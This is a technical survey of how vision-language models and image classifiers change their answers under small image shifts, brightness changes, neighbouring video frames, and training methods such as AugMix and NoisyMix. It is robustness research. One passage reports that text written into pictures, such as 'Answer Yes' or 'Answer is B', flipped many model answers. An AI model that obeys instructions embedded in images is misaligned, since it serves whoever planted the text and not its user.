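A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested such models on 27 altered versions of each picture. Eight were shifted circularly to the left or right by 4 to 16 pixels. The rest were padded or cropped, slightly shrunk, rotated by 30 degrees, or overlaid with short texts. The paper compared the models on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so that a model cannot succeed by ignoring the picture.

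For the eight shifts, the results on NaturalBench were:

| Model | Answers changed per shift | Questions with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |

The last two models are closed, and Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only 560 pictures. Shifts affected fewer of the closed models' answers than of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, but the closed models were no steadier than the other open models. LLaVA's low rates may partly reflect its preprocessing, which shrinks every picture to 336 pixels. This reduces a four-pixel shift in a picture 1,000 pixels wide to little more than one pixel.

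The changes cluster in certain questions. Each of the eight shifts changes 8% of GPT-4o's answers, an average of 0.64 changes per question, but only 19% of questions are affected. GPT-4o therefore changes its answer to an affected question at three or four of the eight shifts on average. On SEEDBench, another test, shifts affected 31% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to questions about counting or reading text, but only 14% of its answers to questions about the overall scene.

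Text written in the picture had a much larger effect. Phrases such as "Answer 'Yes'" changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 92% of pictures. Here the model is following an instruction, which is a different problem from instability under small changes.

Stability helps predict whether an answer is correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of NaturalBench questions correctly, and 88% of those where no visual change altered its answer. These stable questions made up 71% of the set, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no question. The model's confidence provides much of the same information, as it had a correlation of 0.76 with visual stability.

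Stability in small models can help predict errors in a large one. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses the open models' stability to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash will answer correctly. At a threshold where 92% of the selected answers were correct, the classifier captured 40% of Gemini's correct answers. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence captured 21% at the same precision.

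### Random decoding and answer format

Language models often choose each word partly at random, so an answer can change even when the image stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned this sampling off by default. They also used questions that had a few fixed answers or called for a one-word reply, and ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, so that a harmless rewording would rarely count as a flip.

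Closed models may still vary between runs. In *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about Karnaugh maps, which are grids used to simplify logic circuits. On unaltered pictures, it scored 80.0% by majority vote over repeated answers but 73.3% when the answers had to be consistently right. A good control for a test with eight shifts would be to ask about the unaltered picture eight more times and count how often the answer changes. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), longer prompts reduced flips under image changes.

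In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by calculating the probability of each multiple-choice option and taking the likeliest as the prediction, rather than having the model write its answer. They repeated the main test on four separate sets of 3,500 SEEDBench pictures, and the standard deviation of flip rates across sets was at most half a percentage point.

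With this method, a circular shift changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, and at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 16.8% of pictures. Both figures are close to those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with written answers, so flips at this rate do not depend on random decoding. Across all perturbations, 37.6% of pictures had at least one changed answer. These perturbations include rotation by 30 degrees and written instructions such as "Answer is B", which alone affected 23.9% of pictures.

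Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points across 27,944 shifted pictures, because 694 answers went from right to wrong while 618 went from wrong to right. Models that find items on a computer screen show a similar pattern. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), changes to the screen's visual style made 378 of 4,680 predictions wrong and corrected 320 others, with no statistically clear change in accuracy.

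A shift or rotation might change the correct answer to a question about where something is, so Wani and colleagues also tested 100 pictures with changes that leave every object in place. Blur changed 8.0% of answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, and brightness and contrast adjustments at most 1.8%, so flips also occur when the correct answer cannot have changed.

### Changed answers and changed representations

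Wani and colleagues also measured how far each perturbation moves the model's internal representation, as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated pictures. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a shift moved it by 4%, a rotation by 9%, and written instructions by 78%. The evidence for the paper's claim that the representation can change greatly while the answer stays the same therefore comes mainly from written text. Shifts change about 6% of answers, even though they usually move the representation very little.

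This is compatible with DINOv2's frequent changes of nearest neighbour. A small movement in the representation can reorder two candidates that are almost equally close, just as it can flip an answer when two options have nearly equal scores, so neither result is evidence that the representation has moved far.

The direction in which an image change moves a model's internal state may matter more than the size of the movement. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how far image changes moved the internal state of Gemma-3-12B, an open vision-language model. The average was 15.2 units when the answer flipped and 15.6 when it did not. Rosenfeld and colleagues, however, found larger internal changes when the answer flipped, although the gap narrowed in the last layers under visual changes.

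The direction in which the features change probably also explains why DINOv2's predicted labels are more stable than its nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour search counts differences in every direction, including those unrelated to the class, which a trained classifier can learn to ignore. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a simple layer to label each pixel from DINOv2's features, and a circular shift lowered its score only from 0.762 to 0.760. They expect such a layer to give less protection when training data is scarce, because it has fewer examples from which to learn what to ignore.

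### Whether larger models are steadier

Comparing sizes within one model family is a more direct test of the scale hypothesis than comparing unrelated models. Wani and colleagues did this on SEEDBench for three families:

| Model | Accuracy | Pictures with at least one changed answer, all perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
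| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

No larger model was steadier than the smallest in its family, but the comparison has weaknesses. The 32B model's accuracy is implausibly low, which Wani and colleagues attribute to their scoring method. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model that makes little use of the picture is less likely to change its answer when the picture changes. The totals also include written instructions, which larger models may follow more readily. However, the share of pictures affected by shifts also rose, from 22.9% with Gemma's 4B model to 35.5% with its 12B model, so the instructions alone do not explain Gemma's result.

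*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which measured accuracy loss rather than flips in 11 open models, likewise found that robustness does not consistently increase with the number of parameters. Among the mildest versions of 42 corruptions, the largest loss was 7.0 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, 8.3 for the 8B model and 6.1 for the 30B model. A mild "glass" blur, which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6.

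GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest closed models for which a search found flip rates. Jung and colleagues tested them on physics questions with pictures, using 15 versions of each picture made slightly brighter or darker at random. They did not test these models on shifted pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
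| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The more accurate models changed their answers less often, which supports the scale hypothesis. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are almost equally accurate, and one had more than twice as many flips as the other. Some of their flips may come from variation between runs. Jung and colleagues removed this variation from the open models, and repeating one complete test reproduced all 1,040 answers exactly. They report no such check for the closed models.

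The open models' rates are far above the 1.8% that Wani and colleagues found for a single change in brightness. Part of the gap comes from making fifteen attempts per question. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of changing the answer, 24% of questions would flip at least once. The physics questions also require several steps of reasoning. In a robot task shown by Jung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text for two nearly identical pictures until one answer said "a new task" and the other "another task". The two answers then ended in different conclusions. The model's confidence on the unaltered picture hardly predicted whether its answer would flip, unlike the margin in an ordinary classifier.

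Large image encoders, the models that turn pictures into features for other programs, are also sensitive to small shifts. Ercan found that averaging over four positions of the patch grid raised the accuracy of matching points between pictures from 24.4% to 28.2% for DINOv2 and from 39.0% to 40.0% for its successor, DINOv3. The smaller gain suggests that DINOv3 depends less on the position of the grid, at least in this task. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes a model that learns to reproduce the features of other large models. It reports that those features contain patterns that depend on position and not on the picture. The training objective includes shifts to keep the model from copying these patterns.

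The evidence supports only a weak form of the scale hypothesis. Better image classifiers keep the same label more often, but size and accuracy explain this at least as well as the amount of training data. Scale has done much less to stabilize representations, and the alias-free design and crop selection both stabilized them far more. In vision-language models, a larger version of the same model is often no more stable, and even the most accurate models tested change some answers when an image becomes slightly brighter or darker.

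## Adjacent frames in natural video

Nearly all the tests so far used changes that researchers designed, whereas the changes between video frames occur naturally. The camera moves, the subject turns, and the light and focus drift, often all at once. The drawback is that the correct label may also change from one frame to the next, because a dog can turn its head away or leave the picture in a fraction of a second.

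### Accuracy on one neighbouring frame

Gu and colleagues built their test from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 video segments, each 15 to 20 seconds long. They drew 56,209 anchor frames from separate shots and took the five frames before and after each one, at 15 frames a second, so the furthest neighbours are a third of a second away. They split the anchors into sets for training, tuning and testing, and used the neighbours only to measure stability. Networks trained on ImageNet alone lost an average of 27% in accuracy on these frames, so Gu and colleagues trained all 24 networks from their shift test on the training anchors.

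Their score is the accuracy on a neighbouring frame x′, given a correct answer on the anchor x:

P(f(x′) = y | f(x) = y)

Comparing average accuracy would not measure stability here, because neighbouring frames are equally hard on average, so new mistakes and corrections roughly cancel out. If accuracy is 85% on both frames and conditional accuracy is 97%, then 3% of the correct answers, or about 2.6% of all frames, go from right to wrong, and an equal number must go from wrong to right. Conditional accuracy does not count these corrections or changes from one wrong answer to another.

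More accurate networks were steadier, and every network was steadier on nearer frames. Part of the link with accuracy could be arithmetic, because a network that makes few errors overall can make only a few on neighbouring frames. The conditional loss cannot exceed about 13% at 88.7% accuracy, the highest in the study, but could reach 38% at 72.5%, the lowest. The best networks lost only about 3%, so this limit alone does not explain their low losses.

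Gu and colleagues calculated the same score for ten synthetic distortions at five strengths and compared the results across the 24 networks. Robustness on video correlated at 0.97 with robustness to translation, 0.96 with robustness to saturation changes and 0.93 with robustness to brightness changes. The correlation was 0.65 for Gaussian noise, 0.40 for JPEG compression and −0.10 for pixelation. Gu and colleagues conclude that small shifts and colour changes are good substitutes where no suitable video exists.

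The low correlations suggest that corruption robustness is not a single property. A network's resistance to pixelation was not a useful predictor of its stability on video, while its resistance to brightness changes was a very good one. Both corruptions count towards mCE, so two networks with the same mCE could differ considerably on video. The high correlations are harder to interpret because more accurate networks did better on shifts, colour changes and video alike. The accuracy gap between the pretrained networks and the others may have raised all these correlations.

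The results for shifts may also show an effect of subsampling. The networks were steadier under shifts of exactly 4 or 8 pixels than under shifts of 1 or 16, possibly because 4 and 8 match the stride. A match should help at 16 pixels too, but a larger shift also brings more new content into the crop.

Failures on video involve much larger changes to individual pixels than adversarial examples do. Gu and colleagues measured the largest change in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, for 10,000 pairs of neighbouring frames. It averaged 213, whereas adversarial changes usually stay below 16. Only 1.6% of all pairs, and fewer than 0.01% of those on which a network failed, were within that range. Frames with such large changes can still look alike, because moving a black edge by one pixel across a white background changes some pixels by the full 255.

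Gu and colleagues also tried six training methods, each with 25 settings, and found that none helped every network design. They report gains of about one percentage point. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved ResNet-152 by 1.2 points, and a penalty on large class scores improved VGG19 by 1.3. Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and its adversarial version, improved MobileNet by 0.8.

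### Frames that people judged similar

Gu and colleagues did not check whether neighbouring frames looked alike. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, had four trained reviewers compare 71,660 pairs of frames. Each pair contained an anchor frame and another frame at most ten frames away. The reviewers rejected a pair if the motion, background or blur changed significantly, or if only one frame showed a distinctive feature such as a dog's face. They looked at one pair at a time because people can overlook large changes when they watch a whole sequence. They then discussed the doubtful pairs together and kept only those that a majority called similar.

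They kept 81% of the pairs and rejected the rest because the frames were too different or had a wrong label. This left 3,139 anchors, usually with 20 similar frames each. Of these, 1,109 form ImageNet-Vid-Robust, from a collection of videos with 30 classes, and 2,030 form YTBB-Robust, from the same YouTube collection that Gu and colleagues used. The YouTube collection gives each frame only one label, and reviewers had to add missing labels to 41% of the anchors they kept. Gu and colleagues could therefore count a change from "dog" to "cat" as a failure in a video that shows both animals, but it would not count as one here.

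The score, pm-k accuracy ("plus or minus k frames"), requires a correct answer on every similar frame within k frames of the anchor:

pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of anchors, b runs over the similar frames around anchor i, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the classifier gets any frame in the set wrong, the whole set counts as wrong, as in Engstrom and colleagues' search for the worst shift. With k = 10, the frames lie within about 0.3 seconds of the anchor. Accuracy on the anchor alone is called pm-0.

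| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, pm-10 | YTBB-Robust, anchor | YTBB-Robust, pm-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on JPEG-compressed pictures | 68.8% | 53.2% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
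| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |

Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The figure of 10 appears too low, because the median drop in their list of 60 networks tested on YTBB-Robust is about 15 points, and only two of those networks, both fine-tuned on video, lost less than 10. The equivalent list for ImageNet-Vid-Robust has a median of 17.

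Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid raised both its anchor accuracy and its pm-10 accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by 13 points, so the gap between typical and worst frames stayed at 15 points. On YTBB-Robust, the gap shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points. Coarser labels did not close the gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained from the start on the 30 video classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000 still lost 16 points.

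Shankar and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet-50 on single corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression, in case artefacts from video compression were causing the failures. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, these networks lost between 15.0 and 18.7 points, at least as many as the ordinary ResNet-50. The JPEG version in the table did best on the anchors, but its pm-10 accuracy was less than one point above the ordinary network's, well within the margin of error of about three points.

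The adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 had one of the smallest drops on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, 13.5 points. (The paper's main table prints 12.4, which does not match the two accuracies beside it.) But the network was also one of the least accurate, with a pm-10 accuracy almost 12 points below the ordinary ResNet-50's. An AlexNet fine-tuned on video had a similar drop, 13.7 points, and was slightly more accurate.

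In the 2021 version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to minimize the error on the worst frame near each training frame. The accuracy drop fell to 6.4 points, but only because the network had become poor on all frames, with 36.2% accuracy on the anchors and 29.8% for pm-10. They still call the approach promising. They also note that smoothing predictions over time can hide flicker in recorded video but causes a delay in live use, where mistakes may be dangerous.

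Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, also fail on neighbouring frames. They are usually scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and adds fewer false ones. Replacing each anchor frame with the similar frame on which the detector did worst lowered the scores of three detectors by 12.5 to 15.7 points. The scores still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points when only the boxes had to be right, so most of the loss comes from finding objects rather than naming them.

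### Whether the frames themselves explain the failures

A search for the worst frame could pick blurred or damaged frames. The human review is one check on this, because it removed frames that people judged different from the anchor. The fine-tuned ResNet-152 lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10.0 on the YouTube frames before this removal, and 14.6 and 8.2 after it. Most failures therefore occurred on frames that looked like the anchor.

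Compression is harder to rule out. Video files store some frames complete and others as changes from nearby frames. Leaving out the frames that build only on earlier ones reduced ResNet-152's drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points. Shankar and colleagues conclude that compression is not a significant cause. Leaving out these frames also reduced the number of anchors from 1,109 to 415 and probably left fewer neighbours to search, which would itself reduce the drop. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way.

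Some frames are difficult for many networks at once. For each anchor, Shankar and colleagues chose the neighbouring frame that the most networks got wrong and tested every network on it. Accuracy still dropped substantially, though less than when each network was tested on its own worst frame. The shared failures may come from small real differences between frames that reviewers accepted, but each network also has failures of its own. The fine-tuned ResNet-152 lost accuracy on most of the 30 classes, so the failures are not limited to a few unusual subjects.

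### Why one study found a loss of 3% and the other 16%

Gu and colleagues measured the loss on one frame at a chosen distance, whereas pm-10 fails a whole set for a single error among about 20 frames. If each of 20 frames failed independently 1% of the time, the share of sets with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The same network could therefore lose 1% per frame and 18% per set. The gap between the two figures depends on how the failures are spread across videos. For example, if ten videos have 20 neighbouring frames each and the network fails on ten frames in total, the loss is 5% per frame. Pm-10 accuracy is then 90% if all ten failures are in one video, but zero if each video has one.

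Real failures lie between these extremes. If the networks fine-tuned on YouTube frames failed independently on 2% of neighbouring frames, a third of all sets would contain a failure. The accuracy of fine-tuned ResNets on YTBB-Robust dropped by only 8 to 12 points, which suggests that failures cluster in certain videos, just as flips under synthetic changes cluster in certain pictures.

Training also accounts for some of the difference. Gu and colleagues trained all their networks on frames from the same collection as the test, while most of the networks used to calculate the 16-point median had never been trained on video. Human review cannot explain the larger drop, because review made the drop smaller.

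The loss per frame is the relevant figure for a program that labels a single random frame, but pm-10 is closer to the requirement for a program that must not fail at any moment in a third of a second, such as a driving system.

### What pm-10 reveals about flips

Neither score counts flips. A network that labels a dog "cat" on all 21 frames never flips, but pm-10 marks the set as wrong, just as it would if the network alternated between "cat" and "fox".

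The two accuracies bound the share of sets that contain a flip. The drop between them is a lower bound, because a network that is right on the anchor and wrong on a neighbour must have changed its answer. The upper bound is roughly the share of sets with any wrong answer, because a set with one label and only right answers contains no flip. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the bounds are 15% and about 48%, a range too wide to rank networks by stability.

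These limits apply to changes between broad classes. The 30 classes in ImageNet-Vid-Robust cover 293 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Shankar and colleagues converted each network's predictions to the broader classes. A change from "beagle" to "basset" counts as a flip on ImageNet-P but not on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, since both are dogs.

*Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) describes video consistency, a measure of agreement across frames for networks that label every pixel. It is calculated over the pixels whose true label stays the same for a run of frames, and gives the share whose predicted label also stays the same. A pixel that keeps the same wrong label therefore counts as stable. The same calculation for whole images would give a flip rate for natural video.

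### Corruption accuracy as a predictor

With only 24 networks, Gu and colleagues could not easily separate stability on video from general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, including many trained specifically to resist corruption or attack. Four of its six researchers had also worked on the study by Shankar and colleagues, which used the same two video sets.

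A line fitted to ordinary networks predicts pm-10 accuracy from anchor accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its actual pm-10 accuracy minus this prediction. If the line predicts 60% and the network reaches 65%, its effective robustness is five points. Most special training methods gave little or no effective robustness. Adversarially trained networks were the main exception, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Yet adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's pm-10 accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 on YTBB-Robust, because it made the network less accurate overall.

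Taori and colleagues then calculated effective robustness for each synthetic corruption in the same way and correlated it with effective robustness on video. They left the ordinary networks out of this step. The table sets their correlations beside those of Gu and colleagues, who did not adjust for accuracy:

| Distortion | Not adjusted for accuracy, YouTube frames | Adjusted, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Adjusted, YTBB-Robust |
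|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The adjustment almost reverses the order. Colour changes, which had seemed the best substitutes for video, now predict little, while JPEG compression and pixelation predict a good deal. Taori and colleagues argue that the high correlations for colour came from accuracy, since accurate networks do better on both colour changes and video. One of their networks had trained on pictures with altered saturation. Its accuracy fell only 1% under such changes, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but fell 18% on video, hardly better than the ordinary network's 19%. This is good evidence that resistance to colour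 changes does not by itself make a network steady on video.

Adversarial training may still confound the adjusted correlations. Adversarially trained networks did unusually well on video for their accuracy, and Taori and colleagues found that such training made networks worse on contrast changes. A large group of these networks could produce both the positive correlations for noise and compression and the negative one for contrast. The highest correlation with video, 0.84 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, was with resistance to adversarial attacks. Correlations calculated without the adversarially trained networks would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper does not list them.

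Averaged over all corruptions, the correlation between corruption robustness and pm-10 robustness was 0.65 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues describe the relation between synthetic and natural robustness as weak at most, and in an appendix they call the video results "largely uncorrelated". That description understates their own video figures, though it fits ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, where the correlation was about 0.25. On video, corruption robustness accounts for roughly 27% to 42% of the variation in effective robustness.

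### Networks trained on more pictures

The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), lists results on both video sets for four models trained on at least hundreds of millions of images. Like OpenCLIP, CLIP learned from captioned images. It can classify without further training ("zero-shot") by choosing the class name that best fits an image, or it can use a new last layer trained on ImageNet.

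| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, pm-10 | YTBB-Robust, anchor | YTBB-Robust, pm-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 88.0% | 82.1% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pictures | 85.8% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 57.7% |
| CLIP, new last layer | 89.1% | 77.2% | 68.7% | 63.1% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 88.5% |

Zero-shot CLIP has by far the highest accuracy, but Noisy Student has smaller drops, 5.9 and 4.2 points compared with 6.1 and 6.7 for CLIP. The Instagram ResNeXt drops by 13.6 and 11.2 points, although its anchor accuracy is close to Noisy Student's, so a large training set alone does not ensure small drops. Noisy Student had a similar advantage on ImageNet-P, so the benefit of training it for consistent answers seems to carry over to video, which the training was not designed for.

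The two versions of CLIP use the same image encoder and differ only in the last step. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, accuracy dropped 11.9 points for the version with a new last layer and 6.1 points for the zero-shot version, which uses class names. The zero-shot version's advantage probably comes largely from classifying directly into the test's broad classes, while the other version must first classify into ImageNet's much finer ones. On YTBB-Robust, the zero-shot version was far more accurate, but its accuracy dropped slightly more.

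The newest scores found for these video sets are from Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, who also tested CLIP on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Their video score is the average of pm-0 and pm-10 accuracy:

| Network | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-P mFR | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 39.2% | 57.9 | 60.1% | 50.1% |
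| ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP | 26.7% | 113.7 | 64.9% | 56.7% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 60.1% | 33.2 | 81.8% | 64.8% |
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot CLIP | 43.9% | 64.9 | 80.3% | 64.1% |

Both CLIP networks flipped about twice as often on ImageNet-P as their standard counterparts and were much less accurate on corrupted pictures. Yet on video, CLIP's ResNet-50 did better than the standard ResNet-50, and its transformer did almost as well as the standard one. The broad video classes probably explain part of this, because they hide many of the flips between similar classes that raise a network's mFR. Wang and colleagues also suspect that CLIP's training pictures overlap with natural test sets. They publish only the average of the anchor and worst-frame accuracies, so it is unclear whether CLIP's ResNet-50 had a smaller drop between the two or was better at recognising the objects.

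## Training and inference methods aimed at steady predictions

Ordinary training penalises a classifier for wrong labels but not for giving different predictions on two similar images. Several methods add agreement between such predictions as a second goal, either during training or when the network runs on video. Researchers can use these methods to test whether improving stability also improves accuracy on corrupted images.

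### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, show two neighbouring video frames that look identical to a person. A network's score for "fox" was 27% on one and 63% on the other. Their remedy is to make a noisy copy x′ of each training picture x and minimise

L₀(x) + α D(f(x), f(x′))

L₀ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and α sets the weight given to their agreement. For classifiers, D is the cross-entropy −Σⱼ P(j | x) log P(j | x′), where P(j | x) is the probability the network assigns to class j.

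The label penalty applies only to the clean picture. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained on noisy copies as ordinary examples, the network learned its main task less well. Its score on a test of ranking similar images fell from 7,312 to 6,300 with mild noise and to 5,065 with stronger noise.

The agreement term depends on probabilities and does not count flips. With only two classes, a drop in the probability of "beagle" from 51% to 49% flips the prediction but raises D by 0.0008 above its value for identical outputs, while a drop from 90% to 60% raises it by 0.23 without causing a flip. A network can therefore reduce this loss substantially with little reduction in its flip rate.

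On ImageNet, stability training barely changed the accuracy of Inception, a convolutional network, on clean pictures (77.8% before, 77.9% after), but raised it from 61.1% to 67.9% on heavily compressed JPEGs. Zheng and colleagues did not count how often the classifier's predictions flipped.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested stability training and found little benefit. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 for five passes through the training data, with three strengths of uniform noise and three values of α. All nine versions had a worse mCE than the original network, and the method did not help even with types of noise absent from the training. The version that did best on the tuning sequences had an mFR of 57, compared with 58 for the original. They conclude that a method should be tested on many kinds of change, because a gain on JPEGs alone can mislead.

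Their trial is weak evidence against the general idea because it was short and used values of α no higher than 0.1, whereas Zheng and colleagues searched up to 1. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, report better results on ImageNet. In their tests, stability training matched or beat data augmentation for specific distortions and helped with a wider range of distortions that the network had not trained on.

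### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, one of the methods Gu and colleagues tried on video frames, replaces the noisy copy with an adversarial one. Researchers soon found attacks that bypassed it, so its value as a defence is doubtful. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a public ResNet-50 fine-tuned with it had 41% fewer flips on Tiny ImageNet-P and a 40% lower top-5 distance.

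These results are compatible because a method can make most small changes harmless and still leave a few that an attacker can find. Hendrycks and Dietterich do not report this network's accuracy on clean or corrupted images, so the result cannot show whether stability improved independently of accuracy.

Adversarial training, which penalises wrong labels on adversarial pictures, can reduce flips without making a network better at withstanding corruption. In *NoisyMix*, Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's mFR was 43% lower (33.3 against 58.0), but it was less accurate on both clean pictures (63.9% against 76.1%) and ImageNet-C (32.1% against 39.2%). Each network kept about half of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures, so adversarial training did not improve robustness to corruption even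 relative to its lower clean accuracy.

### AugMix

AugMix also asks for agreement between copies, but makes the copies much more varied. Hendrycks and colleagues produce each one in three steps:

1. Run the picture through three separate chains, each made of one to three random operations such as rotation, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Blend the three results with random weights.
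3. Blend that mixture with the original picture, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations can distort a picture beyond recognition, and blending keeps the copy closer to the original. The network receives the original and two such copies. As in stability training, the label penalty applies only to the original. A second penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the three lists of class probabilities with their average M:

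JS = ⅓ (KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) + KL(p₃ ‖ M))

Here KL(p ‖ M) is the sum over classes of p log(p/M). If the network gives "beagle" 80%, 60% and 40% on the three versions and "basset" the rest, M is 60% beagle and 40% basset, and the penalty is 0.058. The penalty is zero when all three outputs are identical, even if they are wrong, so only the label term keeps the network from giving every picture the same answer.

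Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of the method from a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with broad layers, and measured its error on corrupted CIFAR pictures:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain and agreement penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
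| Blended chains and agreement penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, varied training images account for most of the gain, and the agreement penalty adds about two points. The table does not cover flips, for which the penalty may matter more. There is some evidence for this on ImageNet, where training with the same operations but without blending or the penalty lowered mCE from 80.6 to 76.1 and mFR from 57.2 to 52.2. AugMix reached 68.4 and 37.4, so blending and the penalty together lowered mCE by a further 7.7 points and mFR by 14.8. Counting the flips of a network trained with blending but no penalty would separate their effects.

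AugMix's results for stability and corruption accuracy are not quite comparable, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out training operations that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions but kept rotation and translation, which are two of ImageNet-P's ten perturbations. This overlap explains only part of the drop in flips. Flips under motion blur, which AugMix does not train on, fell by 52%, compared with 42% under translation and 40% under rotation.

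### Whether both scores improve

NoisyMix extends AugMix. It blends pairs of training pictures, or their internal features, along with their labels, and adds noise to the blends. It then penalises disagreement between blends of clean pictures and blends of AugMix copies. Erichson and colleagues compared it with other ways of training ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mFR |
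|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 58.0 |
| Adversarial training | 63.9% | 32.1% | 33.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 74.9% | 45.2% | 54.4 |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 45.7% | 56.5 |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 46.2% | 56.4 |
| Manifold Mixup | 76.7% | 43.9% | 56.0 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 41.0% | 58.6 |
| Puzzle Mix | 78.7% | 44.6% | 55.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 37.6 |
| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 52.3% | 28.5 |

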